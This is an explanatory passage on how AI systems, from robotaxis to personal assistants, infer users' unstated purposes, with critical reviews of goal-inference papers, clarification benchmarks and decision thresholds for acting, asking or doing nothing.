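The passenger may not plan well, especially if she is frightened. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) accounts for this by modelling people as planners who look only part of the way ahead. The modelled agent searches through a limited number of possible situations, forms a partial plan to reach a promising one, and carries it out. It plans again when it reaches the end of that plan or when something unexpected happens.

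The observer starts with a large set of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. As the agent acts, the observer extends the plans that have run out and gives more weight to the guesses that match the agent's actions. This lets it update its estimate of the goal during the trip without first working out a complete plan for every goal.

One test of the program uses a maze with gems behind locked doors and keys that work only once. An agent spends its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, without noticing that it needed to collect two other keys. It can no longer reach the gem. The program still correctly infers that the agent was trying to get the blue gem, whereas a method that assumes people succeed would rule that out.

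A woman with chest pain could make a similar mistake by asking for the main entrance because she has only thought as far as getting to the hospital. Her choice is strong evidence against an emergency if the system assumes that people plan carefully, but much weaker evidence if it allows for people who plan only a step or two ahead. The woman who plans well but wrongly believes that the emergency department is just behind the main entrance is harder to model. Baker and colleagues' model assumes that people know their surroundings, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model is mainly about limited foresight.

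In a pilot study, eight people guessed the agent's goal on ten routes through the gem maze, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful. The program's estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with theirs, compared with 0.51 for an older method that treats mistakes as random slips. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tried the program on routes and block towers produced by five people. After seeing three quarters of the actions, it picked the right gem from three options 79 per cent of the time and the right word from five options 73 per cent of the time.

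These are good results, but they depend on the observer having a roughly correct model of how people plan. On the spelling task, accuracy fell from 87 to 43 per cent when the agent judged its progress more crudely than the observer assumed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the agent behaving more randomly. The drop also illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's point that an observer needs assumptions about planning that can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

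### When the true purpose is not on the list

Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the purposes someone has listed. A purpose left off the list has a prior of zero, so no evidence can raise its probability. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only finite sets of goals, while the goals people pursue are easily infinite in number.

A nurse might take a taxi to the hospital's staff entrance at half past five in the morning, when the company's list of purposes contains only emergencies, appointments and collecting relatives. Again using illustrative figures, the likelihood of such a trip is 0.001 for an emergency, 0.001 for an appointment and 0.004 for collecting relatives. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.00005, 0.00045 and 0.002. Dividing each by their total, 0.0025, gives an 80 per cent probability that she is collecting relatives, so the car may wait at the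 door during her twelve-hour shift.

The total shows how well the listed purposes explain the trip, which the final percentages do not. If the list were complete, only one hospital trip in 400 would look like this one. A system that checks the total before dividing can detect that none of its explanations fits well, and its designers can look for a missing one. Suppose they add "going to work" with a prior of 10 per cent, scale down the other priors to make room, and estimate that half of hospital workers' trips look like the nurse's. The probability that she is going to work is then 95.7 per cent.

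Designers could also add "something else" to the list of purposes. This keeps the system from assigning too much probability to the other purposes, but designers still have to decide how likely a passenger with an unknown purpose is to take any particular action.

The check fails when a missing purpose resembles one on the list. If a woman in labour asks to go quickly and the camera software misclassifies her contractions as chest pain, the system will calculate a 92.4 per cent probability of an emergency. About one trip in 41 would produce those two observations even if the list were complete, so the total is not low enough to suggest that a purpose is missing. She does need to get to the hospital soon, but the car will take her to the emergency department instead of the maternity unit.

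### Spoken commands to vehicles

None of these experiments involved a passenger in a car. According to *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2026), most research on what passengers want has treated it as spoken language or simple commands such as "slow down", which the system turns directly into driving actions.

*Jev with Foresight* (2026) tests how often a driving system does what the passenger intends, using 26 free-form commands in 20 traffic scenes. To succeed, the system must change the average speed by at least 2 metres per second when asked to go faster or slower, and drop below 1 metre per second when asked to stop. It must also refuse unsafe requests and understand that "Don't drive too fast" isn't a request for speed. In the first ten scenes, it succeeded 90 per cent of the time when it interpreted the command before driving, compared with 65 per cent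 when the raw words went straight to the driving step. The difference came mainly from paraphrases and commands in Chinese.

In the test, the passenger's intent means a change in how the car moves, so the 90 per cent figure measures how well the system understands a request, regardless of the reason behind it. Once a passenger is in a hurry, greater urgency also makes little difference to the car's speed, since the three fastest commands all produced about 26 metres per second.

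Braoui and colleagues' robotaxi assistant sends the controller only a number for one of three commands, such as 0 for "drive faster", so it leaves out the passenger's purpose even when she states it. If she says, "Hurry, I've got chest pains," the controller receives a 0, just as it would if she were late for lunch.

### Intent2Drive

Luo and colleagues built a system called Intent2Drive to infer more of the intent behind a request. They recruited 226 adults to describe realistic driving situations in questionnaires and interviews, then turned the answers into 1,120 written records. Each record contains what the passenger says, personal attributes such as age and occupation, internal states such as anxiety or nausea, and behaviour such as posture and gaze. It also describes any emergency during the ride and briefly summarises the scenario.

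Luo and colleagues then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, write one altered version of each record, bringing the total to 2,240. They held back 240 real records for testing and used the other 2,000 to train and tune a small language model.

For each test record, the trained model fills in five fields about the passenger: goal, urgency, condition, preference and risk tolerance. It then gives the car a trip objective, which is essentially a destination, and a driving objective, which is aggressive, standard or conservative. The table shows how often each answer was right, the same model's scores before training, and the best score on each field among three larger general-purpose models.

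| Field | Intent2Drive | Same model before training | Best of three larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 69.8% | 5.6% | 76.3% |
| Urgency | 85.0% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| Condition | 76.7% | 17.5% | 63.8% |
| Preference | 84.6% | 52.9% | 76.3% |
| Risk tolerance | 90.4% | 9.2% | 23.8% |
| Trip objective | 81.3% | 37.5% | 67.1% |
| Driving objective | 85.4% | 60.8% | 69.6% |

Intent2Drive scored lowest on the goal field, well below its score for urgency. The goal score averages two scores, one for the trip's purpose and one for its destination, which taxi passengers normally enter themselves. Luo and colleagues don't report the two scores separately. If the model got the destination right about as often as the trip objective, it got the purpose right only about 58 per cent of the time.

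A larger model, Kimi K2.5, did better on the goal without any training on these records. But it scored only 4.2 per cent on urgency, where the answer is always low, medium or high and random guessing would get about a third right. Luo and colleagues attribute this to difficulty fitting answers into the required categories. Much of Intent2Drive's lead on those fields therefore probably comes from learning the expected labels, so it is weak evidence that Intent2Drive understands passengers better.

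Luo and colleagues also measured how much each kind of information helped by starting with the passenger's words and adding the other kinds one at a time. The table gives the average accuracy for the five passenger fields and for the two objectives, with the gain from each addition in brackets.

| Information available | Passenger fields | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 46.5% | 51.3% |
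| Personal attributes added | 50.4% (+3.8) | 54.0% (+2.7) |
| Internal states added | 61.3% (+11.0) | 57.5% (+3.5) |
| Behaviour added | 62.2% (+0.8) | 58.5% (+1.0) |
| Emergency added | 63.1% (+1.0) | 59.0% (+0.4) |
| Scenario added | 81.3% (+18.2) | 83.3% (+24.4) |

The scenario summary produced by far the largest gain, but in the published examples it often contains the answer. One summary describes a mother who "urgently needs to reach the hospital due to a family accident", and the correct goal is "Reach the hospital due to a family accident". Another describes an executive rushing to the airport for a last-minute business trip, and the correct goal is to catch a flight for that trip. A third mentions a man's early-morning bird survey, which is also the correct goal. Correct answers in these cases mostly show that the model understood the summary, which a real car would not have.

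The scores without the scenario are closer to what a car could achieve, but they are probably still too high. Participants reported their own internal states, while a car would have to infer anxiety from a face or a voice. In one example, the emergency field includes the statement that the passenger "prioritizes physical comfort over punctuality", which nearly answers the question about her preference. Behaviour may also be more useful than the scores suggest, because it was added after the internal states. A tense posture adds little to a record that already describes the passenger as anxious, but a car's camera might pick up only the posture.

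Another problem is that the model was trained or tuned on near-copies of the test cases. GPT-4o produced an altered version of each of the 1,120 real records, including the 240 in the test set, changing only one to three details and keeping the same scenario summary. Luo and colleagues put all the altered versions into the training and validation sets, and checked only that the test set shared no exact duplicates with them. The near-copies may have helped the model particularly with inferring the goal, since a different driving style seldom changes why somebody is travelling. They would help less with the driving objective, which GPT-4o had deliberately changed.

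Another weakness is that GPT-4o extracted the labels for the five passenger fields from participants' own accounts and judged whether the model's free-text answers matched those labels in meaning. Luo and colleagues accept that the results therefore measure agreement with approximate labels and can't show whether the model recovered what passengers had in mind. The labels for the two objectives are more reliable because passengers reviewed them.

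Luo and colleagues' central idea is that a system should work out the passenger's state before deciding what the car should do. To test this, they trained another version that infers the objectives without that step. Inferring the state first raised accuracy from 79.2 to 81.3 per cent on the trip objective and from 81.3 to 85.4 per cent on the driving objective. In a test of 240 cases, that is about five and ten more correct answers, respectively. With so few cases, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the benefit may be real but is far from certain. Writing down a purpose could still be useful because an engineer can inspect it and a passenger can correct it.

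Luo and colleagues tested the driving in simulation, so nobody rode in a car, and they matched passengers to traffic scenes by hand. In their demonstration, changing the driving objective from conservative to aggressive made the car overtake earlier, as they intended. They didn't test whether passengers would find the ride comfortable or feel that the car had understood them.

### An urgent trip that calls for gentle driving

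In the family accident example, the mother is holding her one-month-old baby and asks the car to drive as smoothly as possible because every bump makes her worry that he will wake or cry. The correct answers describe her as anxious, with high urgency, a preference for comfort and a low tolerance for risk, and the correct driving objective is conservative. In another example, a mother is hurrying to a child who has been waiting alone at school as it gets dark. Her urgency is also high, but she prefers efficiency, and the correct driving objective is aggressive.

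A car that considered only the purpose of the first mother's trip, or only its urgency, would probably drive fast and upset her. It therefore needs to consider a passenger's preferences as well as her purpose. She wants to reach the hospital soon, but she is willing to arrive a little later to spare the baby a rough ride. The car could serve both wishes by looking for a route with less traffic or fewer speed bumps.

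The passenger's purpose matters most when she arrives. Her husband is in the car with her, so the injured person is presumably another relative. She may need the emergency department's waiting room, a ward or a relatives' room, and somebody at the hospital could tell her which. Intent2Drive lists her trip objective only as "Hospital". The objective would presumably be the same for a passenger having a heart attack, one with an appointment and one collecting relatives, so a system could score 100 per cent on this field without distinguishing between these purposes.

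Intent2Drive also gives a single answer for each field, without a probability. In the illustrative example, an appointment is the most probable purpose after the passenger says "quickly", at 48.2 per cent. A system that reports only its best guess would answer "appointment" and leave out the 16.1 per cent chance of an emergency.

### What location records can add

Records of past travel are another source of evidence. *Uncertainty-Aware Trip Purpose Inference from GPS Trajectories via POI Semantic Zones* (2026) combines GPS traces with points of interest (mapped places such as shops, offices and clinics). Such a map can help distinguish a trip to a supermarket from a trip to a school, but it is less useful for a trip to a hospital, where people go for treatment, to visit or collect someone, or to work.

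The length of the stay helps distinguish some purposes. A passenger who leaves after ten minutes with two more people was probably picking them up, and one who stays for twelve hours, four days a week, probably works there. An appointment and a visit are easier to confuse, because either may last an hour and happen every Tuesday. The record is also complete only after the trip is over, which is soon enough for a transport planner studying last year's traffic but too late to help a self-driving taxi choose an entrance.

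A taxi company could still use past trips to set better priors. If a passenger has gone to the cardiology clinic every Tuesday at ten for the past two months and books the same trip again, the prior for an appointment should be higher than 45 per cent. But the company should be careful about lowering the prior for an emergency to compensate, because someone who attends a heart clinic every week is also more likely than most passengers to have a heart attack on the way.

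## Finding the unstated goal behind an instruction to an assistant

A personal assistant usually can't see its user, so it must infer what the user is trying to do from the instruction and whatever it can look up. Researchers were studying this kind of inference in the 1970s. In one of their best-known examples, a traveller at a railway station asks the clerk when the Montreal train leaves. He tells her the time and also the platform, which she didn't ask about.

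The computer scientists James Allen and Raymond Perrault analysed this kind of exchange in 1980. On their account, the clerk names the platform because he has worked out what she is trying to do, roughly as follows:

1. She asked when the train leaves, so she wants him to tell her the time.
2. If he tells her, she will know the time, so she wants to know it.
3. People mostly want to know when a train leaves so that they can catch it, so she probably wants to board.
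4. To board, she has to be on the right platform before the train goes.
5. She has given no sign of knowing the platform, and not knowing could make her miss the train, so he tells her.

The first two steps follow a rule from Perrault and Allen's *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (1980). A listener who believes that someone wants to do something can plausibly believe that she also wants its effects. This is close to inverse planning, except that the action the listener observes is a question. Because no such rule guarantees a true conclusion, Perrault and Allen add rough guides for rating how plausible each conclusion is. They tested the method in a program that played a railway information clerk. The method was helped by the fact that people go to such a clerk with only a few kinds of goal, whereas they ask a personal assistant for almost anything.

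The same question can serve different goals, even at a train station. Someone who asks a clerk, "Do you know when the train leaves?" wants to know the departure time. A parent leaving a child there may ask the child the same question only to check that the child knows.

Perrault and Allen also distinguish goals that a speaker means the listener to recognise from goals that the listener works out for himself. A customer who asks a shop assistant where the steaks are may get the reply, "How many do you want?" The shop assistant has inferred that the customer wants steaks and decided to fetch them, though the customer may have meant to get them himself. Both kinds of inference can be helpful, but the speaker has asked for help only with the first kind of goal.

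The station clerk could miss the traveller's goal or invent one she doesn't have. He misses it if he gives only the time, and she may then wait on the wrong platform. He invents one if he starts issuing her a ticket when she was asking on behalf of her brother. An assistant can make both mistakes with one request. Suppose a woman asks it to book a taxi to the hospital for two o'clock, and a letter in her inbox shows that her appointment is in the east wing. If the assistant sends the taxi to the main entrance, it misses part of what she wants. If it also tells her manager that she is ill, it invents a goal, since she never wanted the office to know.

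### When a plan does what the user said but not what she wanted

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, give an exact definition of a request that leaves room for the first mistake. They treat a goal as a set of facts that should be true when the system has finished. Let G_H be the facts the user asks for and G* all the facts she really wants. Let T(π, I, D) be the facts that are true after the system carries out plan π, where I is its actual starting position and D describes what its actions actually do. The request is misaligned with the true goal if there is some plan π for which

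T(π, I, D) ⊇ G_H but T(π, I, D) ⊉ G*

In other words, the system could do everything she said and still leave out something she wanted.

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, illustrate this with a bank's chatbot. A user asks it to pay her rent. She expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but the chatbot takes the shortest route and pays at once from her current account. That empties the account and causes overdraft fees, which she can't pay. In the notation above,

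G_H = {rent paid}

G* = {rent paid, payment at the end of the month, payment by credit card}

The chatbot's plan makes the first set true but not the second. Scheduling the card payment would have made both true.

Under this definition, a request is misaligned if there is a bad plan for carrying it out, even if the system doesn't choose that plan. The request would therefore still have been misaligned if the chatbot had scheduled the card payment, and most short requests are misaligned by this standard. Whether a request is misaligned also depends on what the system can do. If the chatbot could pay bills only by card at the end of the month, "pay my rent" would be a safe request. A bank could therefore prevent some of these errors by restricting the chatbot's actions, without improving its understanding of customers.

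G* describes the outcome more fully, but it still isn't the user's purpose, which is presumably to keep her flat without running out of money before payday. If her card has expired, the three facts in G* can't all come true, and the chatbot can't work out from G* which one to give up. It can work this out from her purpose, which implies that paying from the current account is acceptable if the money will be there on the day.

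Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that asking the user "Is that all you want?" is bound to fail, because the missing facts are often ones the user takes for granted. In their example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea, and the nearest leaves are poor ones at the bottom of a cupboard. She may well forget to mention the quality of the leaves, and she would never think to say that the tea should contain water.

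They suggest using a plan as a clue to the user's goal. Suppose the user tells the robot to fetch a ladder, climb it, take down the good leaves and make the tea. The robot can't climb ladders, but it can work out what she thinks would be true at the end: there would be tea, it would be made from good leaves, the ladder would be by the cupboard, and the robot would have used it. Her goal must be among these facts. The robot then has to find out which of them she cares about, asking as little as possible, and look for its own way to bring them about. Ten unexplained facts have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, so it helps to ask about particular facts. A system can also invent a goal by mistaking something the user expected along the way, such as the robot using the ladder, for something she wanted.

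### Can language models find the missing goals?

Sikes and Sreedharan tested language models on 500 problems of this type, 100 in each of five domains from a long-running planning competition. In Blocksworld, a robot stacks blocks. In Rovers, vehicles collect samples and images on another planet. The other three domains involve deliveries, sandwiches and satellites. Each true goal consisted of two to six facts, and they deleted one to five of these from the goal they gave the robot. They also added two to four facts to the human's picture of the starting position, so that the human had false beliefs about it. They gave each model the human's plan, the human's and the robot's versions of the problem, and the shortened goal, and asked it to name the full goal. An answer counted as correct only if it included every fact in the full goal and nothing else.

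None of the models asked a question, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the prompts told them to name the human's goals, whereas a real user would just ask for the rent to be paid. Alibaba's Qwen model had the best result, finding the complete goal in 52 per cent of the Rovers problems it finished, though it finished only 66 of the 100. It named 75 per cent of the hidden facts in that domain, so many of its wrong answers were nearly right. Complete answers were much rarer in most other domains.

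In a second experiment, Sikes and Sreedharan told each model to ask questions first. Another language model, a version of DeepSeek, had been given the true goals and answered in the human's place. The table shows results for Qwen and Google's Gemma without and with questions, under otherwise identical instructions. The percentages cover only the problems that each model finished.

| Model and domain | Hidden goals found | Answers with invented goals | Complete and correct |
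|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Blocksworld | 33% → 66% | 19% → 38% | 13% → 42% |
| Gemma, Childsnack | 49% → 55% | 19% → 39% | 20% → 18% |
| Gemma, Driverlog | 37% → 52% | 7% → 23% | 31% → 32% |
| Gemma, Rovers | 48% → 60% | 22% → 44% | 22% → 21% |
| Gemma, Satellite | 30% → 37% | 17% → 21% | 4% → 8% |
| Qwen, Blocksworld | 44% → 47% | 25% → 38% | 19% → 27% |
| Qwen, Childsnack | 52% → 48% | 12% → 51% | 24% → 13% |
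| Qwen, Driverlog | 66% → 57% | 7% → 41% | 39% → 31% |
| Qwen, Rovers | 75% → 70% | 5% → 34% | 52% → 37% |
| Qwen, Satellite | 55% → 51% | 5% → 19% | 12% → 11% |

After asking, Gemma found more of the hidden goals in every domain, but its share of complete answers rose substantially only in Blocksworld. Invented goals, shown in the middle column, account for most of this. In Rovers, Gemma missed fewer goals but invented some in twice as many answers, and the two changes cancelled out. Counting only complete answers would have hidden both changes. After asking, Qwen invented goals more often in every domain and found fewer of the hidden ones in all but Blocksworld. Its fall from 52 to 37 per cent in Rovers is a difference of about ten problems.

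It is hard to know how much of this would happen with real users, because DeepSeek was an odd substitute for a person. It often answered by listing every fact in the goal, which left nothing to infer, so some of Gemma's improvement may come from copying. At other times it made false statements, such as that the list of goals in the robot's file was already complete. Sikes and Sreedharan did not count how often it did either. DeepSeek also explained the reasons for steps in the human's plan, and a model could easily mistake such a step for a goal. For example, a rover calibrates its camera to take a picture, just as the tea drinker's robot was to move the ladder to reach the leaves.

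Asking more questions didn't lead to better results either. Gemma averaged two questions per problem and Qwen four, but Gemma improved more. A third model, Mistral, averaged six, but in Blocksworld its share of complete answers rose only from 3 to 7 per cent, and the share with invented goals rose from 82 to 88 per cent.

### Asking a useful question and then stopping

Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, describe RegretBench, a test that scores the whole conversation in which an assistant tries to find out what a user means. It has 6,287 ambiguous factual questions and 377 product searches. Each comes with a hidden list of possible meanings. For example, a question about "the contestant" might refer to a man or a woman, with a different answer for each. A language model plays a user who has one of those meanings in mind. The assistant may ask up to five questions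 and then has to answer. Its score is

reward = 1 if it finds the right meaning, otherwise 0 − cost of the text it writes − penalties

Ta and colleagues penalize questions that don't help separate the possible meanings, as well as further questions once the meaning is clear. The table shows some of their results for factual questions with a cooperative user.

| Assistant | Right meaning | Average turns | Reward |
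|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.44 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.24 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning about equally often, but Llama took nearly twice as many turns and asked more unhelpful questions. K2-Think V2's reward was very low mostly because it wrote so much. It took 3.4 times as many turns as GPT-4.1, but its text cost was about 40 times as high, so its reward is a weaker measure of how good its questions were.

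Ta and colleagues also compare each assistant with a reference planner, a program that chooses from the questions known to separate the possible meanings. They call the difference in reward the assistant's regret, and scale it so that 0 means doing as well as the planner and 1 means doing only as well as the best policy of answering immediately. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest regret, 0.56, so it got a little under half of the benefit available from asking. The planner has an unfair advantage, though, because it starts with the possible meanings and the assistant has to think of them.

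The product searches are closer to the problem of inferring purpose, since what a shopper should buy depends on what she will use it for. Ta and colleagues tested three assistants on these searches. After two or three turns of conversation, none did noticeably better than an assistant that recommended something immediately. On the scaled measure, where lower is better, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.99, Qwen 3.5 Flash 1.07 and Grok 4.1 Fast 2.01.

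The factual questions were also harder when users gave vague or contradictory replies. With a contradictory user, Qwen 3.5 Flash averaged 2.33 turns instead of 1.07, and it found the right meaning 67.1 per cent of the time, down from 71.1. Llama 4 Maverick's success rate hardly changed, but it also took longer.

RegretBench can't distinguish missing a goal from inventing one, because an assistant that picks the wrong meaning from the list does both. Ta and colleagues also kept only questions whose ambiguity is visible in the wording. That is sensible for a fair test, but it excludes requests like "pay my rent" and "book me a taxi to the hospital", which look complete. An assistant that is good at noticing ambiguous questions may still not ask about those.

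In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) present AskBench, a test with 800 conversations based on existing questions in mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning. In half of them, they removed or blurred details that affect the answer. One original question describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain, and asks for the most likely diagnosis given his ECG. The incomplete version says only that "a patient presents with chest pain". A checklist records what is missing, and a language model playing the user reveals a detail only if the assistant asks for it. In the other half, the details are intact, but the user confidently asserts something false that the assistant should correct.

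Zhao and colleagues report how often the final answer was right, how often the assistant got every missing detail before answering, and how often it asked another question when it already had them all. The table gives their results for incomplete questions, including results for a small Qwen model before and after they trained it to ask.

| Assistant | Right answer | Obtained every detail | Asked needlessly |
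|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 11.8% | 0.0% |
| Small Qwen model, untrained | 33.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| Same model, trained on missing details | 61.5% | 67.9% | 3.0% |
| Same model, trained on false claims | 61.7% | 80.7% | 14.1% |

Gemini answered between 86 and 95 per cent of questions correctly on the original tests, so it had most of the knowledge it needed. When details were missing, it usually guessed. Some guesses were right, partly because many of the medical questions are multiple choice. Both trained versions of the small model gave more right answers than Gemini or GPT-4.1 when details were missing, although Gemini beat them on nearly every original test. Asking for the missing details may not explain all of their improvement, because training also raised the small model's scores on most of the original tests. In medicine, its score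 rose from 65 per cent to 94 per cent in one version and 99 per cent in the other. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may ask more readily.

The training also made the model less likely to answer without asking a question first. Zhao and colleagues tested the two trained versions on another set of instructions, some vague and some clear. The untrained model asked for clarification on 65 per cent of the vague instructions, and the trained versions did so on 94 and 100 per cent. But the untrained model carried out every clear instruction without asking, while the trained versions did so only 62.5 and 50 per cent of the time. These percentages suggest that there were only eight clear instructions, so the difference may be only three or four unnecessary questions per version. The scoring used in training could explain these questions. It deducted two points whenever the model answered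 before the last permitted turn, and every practice conversation began with a faulty question, so the training did little to teach the model that some requests are complete.

The missing details in AskBench are facts needed to answer a question, such as a patient's age. An assistant could obtain all of them without learning why the user is asking. The user in the example might be a student revising for an exam or a man sitting beside his father, and only the man needs to be told to call an ambulance before reading about heart traces.

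### Thinking of the right goal

An assistant can ask a useful question only if it has some idea of what the user might want. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that keeps a list of possible goals, written as ordinary sentences, and gives each a probability. Like the taxi in the earlier example, it uses Bayes' rule, but a language model supplies the likelihoods. For each goal, the system tells the model to play a person with that goal and measures the probability it gives to the user's actual words. The words "I'd like something sweet," for example, are more probable from someone who wants cocoa than from someone who wants noodles.

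The list also includes an entry called "Unspecified", for which the language model simulates a person with no stated goal. If the user says, "I'd like something refreshing," neither cocoa nor noodles explains the request well, so "Unspecified" ranks first. The system then delays acting and prompts the language model to suggest new goals. Designers who add "something else" to a taxi's list of purposes have to estimate its likelihoods themselves, but here the language model provides them, based on general patterns in how people talk. Adding "Unspecified" reduced accuracy only slightly. In a test with 20 possible goals, the system ranked a correct one first 94.4 per cent of the time without it and 93.2 per cent with it.

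Ma and colleagues tested the whole system on grocery shopping and on household tasks in a simulator, with a language model again playing the user. Thirteen people rated the shopping baskets and 19 rated the household actions. They rated the system significantly higher than a version that picked goals without calculating probabilities, but no higher than a version that kept no list and worked from the whole conversation. So the list may not improve what the assistant does, although it would let a user see and correct the goals the assistant has inferred.

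Their follow-up, *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), suggests that generating possible goals is harder than choosing among them. The system compares possible goals two at a time, asks a language model which is more likely, and tallies the wins and losses. It was tested on 30 multiple-choice questions, with the right answer standing in for the user's goal. When the right answer was among the 20 candidates, this method ranked it first every time, while asking the model directly for the most likely candidate worked only about 60 per cent of the time. When the system had to generate the candidates itself, its success rate fell to 33.3 per cent, and every other method they tried scored between 27 and 37 per cent.

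A multiple-choice question is a poor model of a user because the system could fail just by not knowing the answer. But other work also treats thinking of candidate goals as the harder step. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) points out that faster methods of inverse planning still don't explain where plausible goals come from when the possibilities are endless. It proposes that the observer samples possible goals from cues in the situation, then uses inverse planning to weigh them.

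An assistant could infer why the woman wants a taxi at two o'clock from sources such as the clinic's letter, a message from her sister on the maternity ward, or an entry in her calendar. If it never opens the letter, it can't suggest the east wing, however well it ranks the alternatives. But each additional source also gives it more chances to infer a goal she doesn't have. It might read the sister's message and order flowers on a day when the woman is going for a scan.

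### What the assistant remembers

Many assistants keep notes about a user between conversations, and these notes are another source of possible goals. They can save the user from repeating herself, but an assistant may also apply them to unrelated requests, an error known as over-personalisation. Suppose an assistant noted last spring that a user went to the hospital every Tuesday to visit her mother. In October she asks for a taxi to the same hospital. The assistant assumes she is visiting her mother again, so it adds a stop at the florist and tells her when visiting hours end. But she is going for her own scan, and her mother may have died in the summer.

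In terms of Bayes' rule, a memory should affect the prior, but what the user says and does today should still be able to outweigh it. Suppose a user tells her assistant to cancel Friday's meetings, and the assistant knows from past occasions that 80 per cent of her cancellations are for travel, 15 per cent for illness and 5 per cent for bereavement. This time the instruction arrives at five o'clock on Friday morning. She usually arranges travel in advance, so only 2 per cent of her travel cancellations come that late, compared with 40 per cent of those for illness and 20 per cent of those for bereavement. These figures are illustrative.

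| Reason | Prior from memory | Likelihood of a 5 a.m. request | Probability after the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling | 80% | 0.02 | 18.6% |
| Ill | 15% | 0.40 | 69.8% |
| Bereaved | 5% | 0.20 | 11.6% |

The memory made travelling the most likely reason, but the time of the request makes illness much more likely. An assistant that reduced the past occasions to the note "cancels Fridays when travelling", and treated the note as a fact, would move the meetings to next week and keep the phone call, which she could take from the train if she were travelling. Treating the note as a fact gives the other two reasons a probability of zero, so the time of the request can't change the assistant's conclusion.

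A developer could check for this by giving an assistant the same request twice, once with an irrelevant memory and once without, and seeing whether the response changes. A second check would use a memory that was once relevant but is now out of date. Neither RegretBench nor AskBench includes these checks. Assistants in RegretBench see only the question and the conversation so far, and Zhao and colleagues note that AskBench does not model personalisation. A good score on either therefore doesn't show how an assistant would behave after a year of storing memories about a user.

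Some memories are safer to reuse than others. A preference for aisle seats will probably still hold next year, but a reason for going to the hospital may last only a few weeks. An assistant that records such a reason should also record the date, and check that an old reason still applies before relying on it.

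## Whether to act on a guess, ask, or do as told

In the hospital example, a passenger who asks to go "quickly" has a 16.1 per cent chance of being in an emergency. The right response depends on how much each option would help her if she is ill and how much trouble it would cause if she isn't.

### The action threshold

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) analysed this trade-off for LookOut, a Microsoft program that scanned a user's email and offered to open the calendar or draft an appointment. LookOut used the words in a message to estimate the probability that the user wanted this help. It was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

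Let G mean that the user has the goal in question, let A mean that the system acts on it, and let u be the value of each outcome to the user. If p is the probability of G, then

value of acting = p × u(A, G) + (1 − p) × u(A, not G)

value of not acting = p × u(not A, G) + (1 − p) × u(not A, not G)

If the guess is right, acting gains u(A, G) − u(not A, G). If it is wrong, acting costs u(not A, not G) − u(A, not G). Setting the two values equal and solving for p gives the *action threshold*, the probability of a purpose above which acting on it is better than not acting:

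p* = cost if wrong / (cost if wrong + gain if right)

Suppose the taxi company is considering three responses to a possible emergency. A remote assistant could check in with the passenger, the car could divert to the emergency entrance, or it could exceed the speed limit. The points below are illustrative and use a different scale from the earlier points for smooth and fast driving.

| Response | Gain if it is an emergency | Cost if it is not | Threshold | Value at 5% | Value at 16.1% | Value at 92.4% |
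|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check in | 50 | 5 | 9.1% | −2.3 | 3.9 | 45.8 |
| Divert | 100 | 25 | 20% | −18.8 | −4.9 | 90.5 |
| Speed | 20 for her, minus 30 for others | 30 | None | −29.0 | −26.8 | −11.5 |

Before the passenger says anything, the probability of an emergency is 5 per cent, and the company should leave her alone. Once she says "quickly", the probability rises to 16.1 per cent. An emergency is still unlikely, but a remote assistant should check in, because doing so has little downside and could help a great deal. Meanwhile, the car should keep heading for the main entrance. If the camera then picks up what looks like chest pain, the probability rises to 92.4 per cent, and diverting is clearly worthwhile.

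Speeding has no threshold because it does more harm than good even when the guess is right. It gains the patient 20 points but puts 30 points of expected harm on other road users, so the company would lose 10 points by speeding even if the passenger was certainly having a heart attack. This result depends on the figures, and on an empty road where the expected harm was only 10 points, the threshold would be 50 per cent. A designer who treats other people's safety as a constraint, rather than something to weigh against the patient's benefit, would reject speeding in either case.

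Being slightly wrong about a threshold matters little. If the passenger says "quickly" and the camera detects no pain, the probability of an emergency is 8.8 per cent, just too low for a check-in, but checking in anyway would lose only about 0.2 points on average. A wrong prior matters more. The company that wrongly believes only 1 per cent of hospital trips are emergencies would put the probability at 3.5 per cent after "quickly". It would never check in on that evidence alone, and would lose 3.9 points on each such trip.

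Horvitz points out that the values change with circumstances. The threshold rises when someone is concentrating on another task, because interrupting them does more harm, and falls when they are in a rush, because failing to help is worse than usual. For the taxi, a queue of ambulances at the emergency entrance might double the harm of a needless diversion from 25 to 50 and raise that threshold to 33 per cent. LookOut also let users set the values or thresholds themselves. A passenger with a heart condition might reasonably ask for check-ins at a lower probability, but she shouldn't decide how much weight the car gives to a cyclist's safety.

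### What a question is worth

Horvitz adds a third option, which is to ask. Asking someone who doesn't want help usually annoys them less than acting on a wrong guess, but asking someone who does want help is slower than helping right away. It is therefore best to do nothing when the probability that the person wants help is below one threshold, to act when it is above a higher one, and to ask in between.

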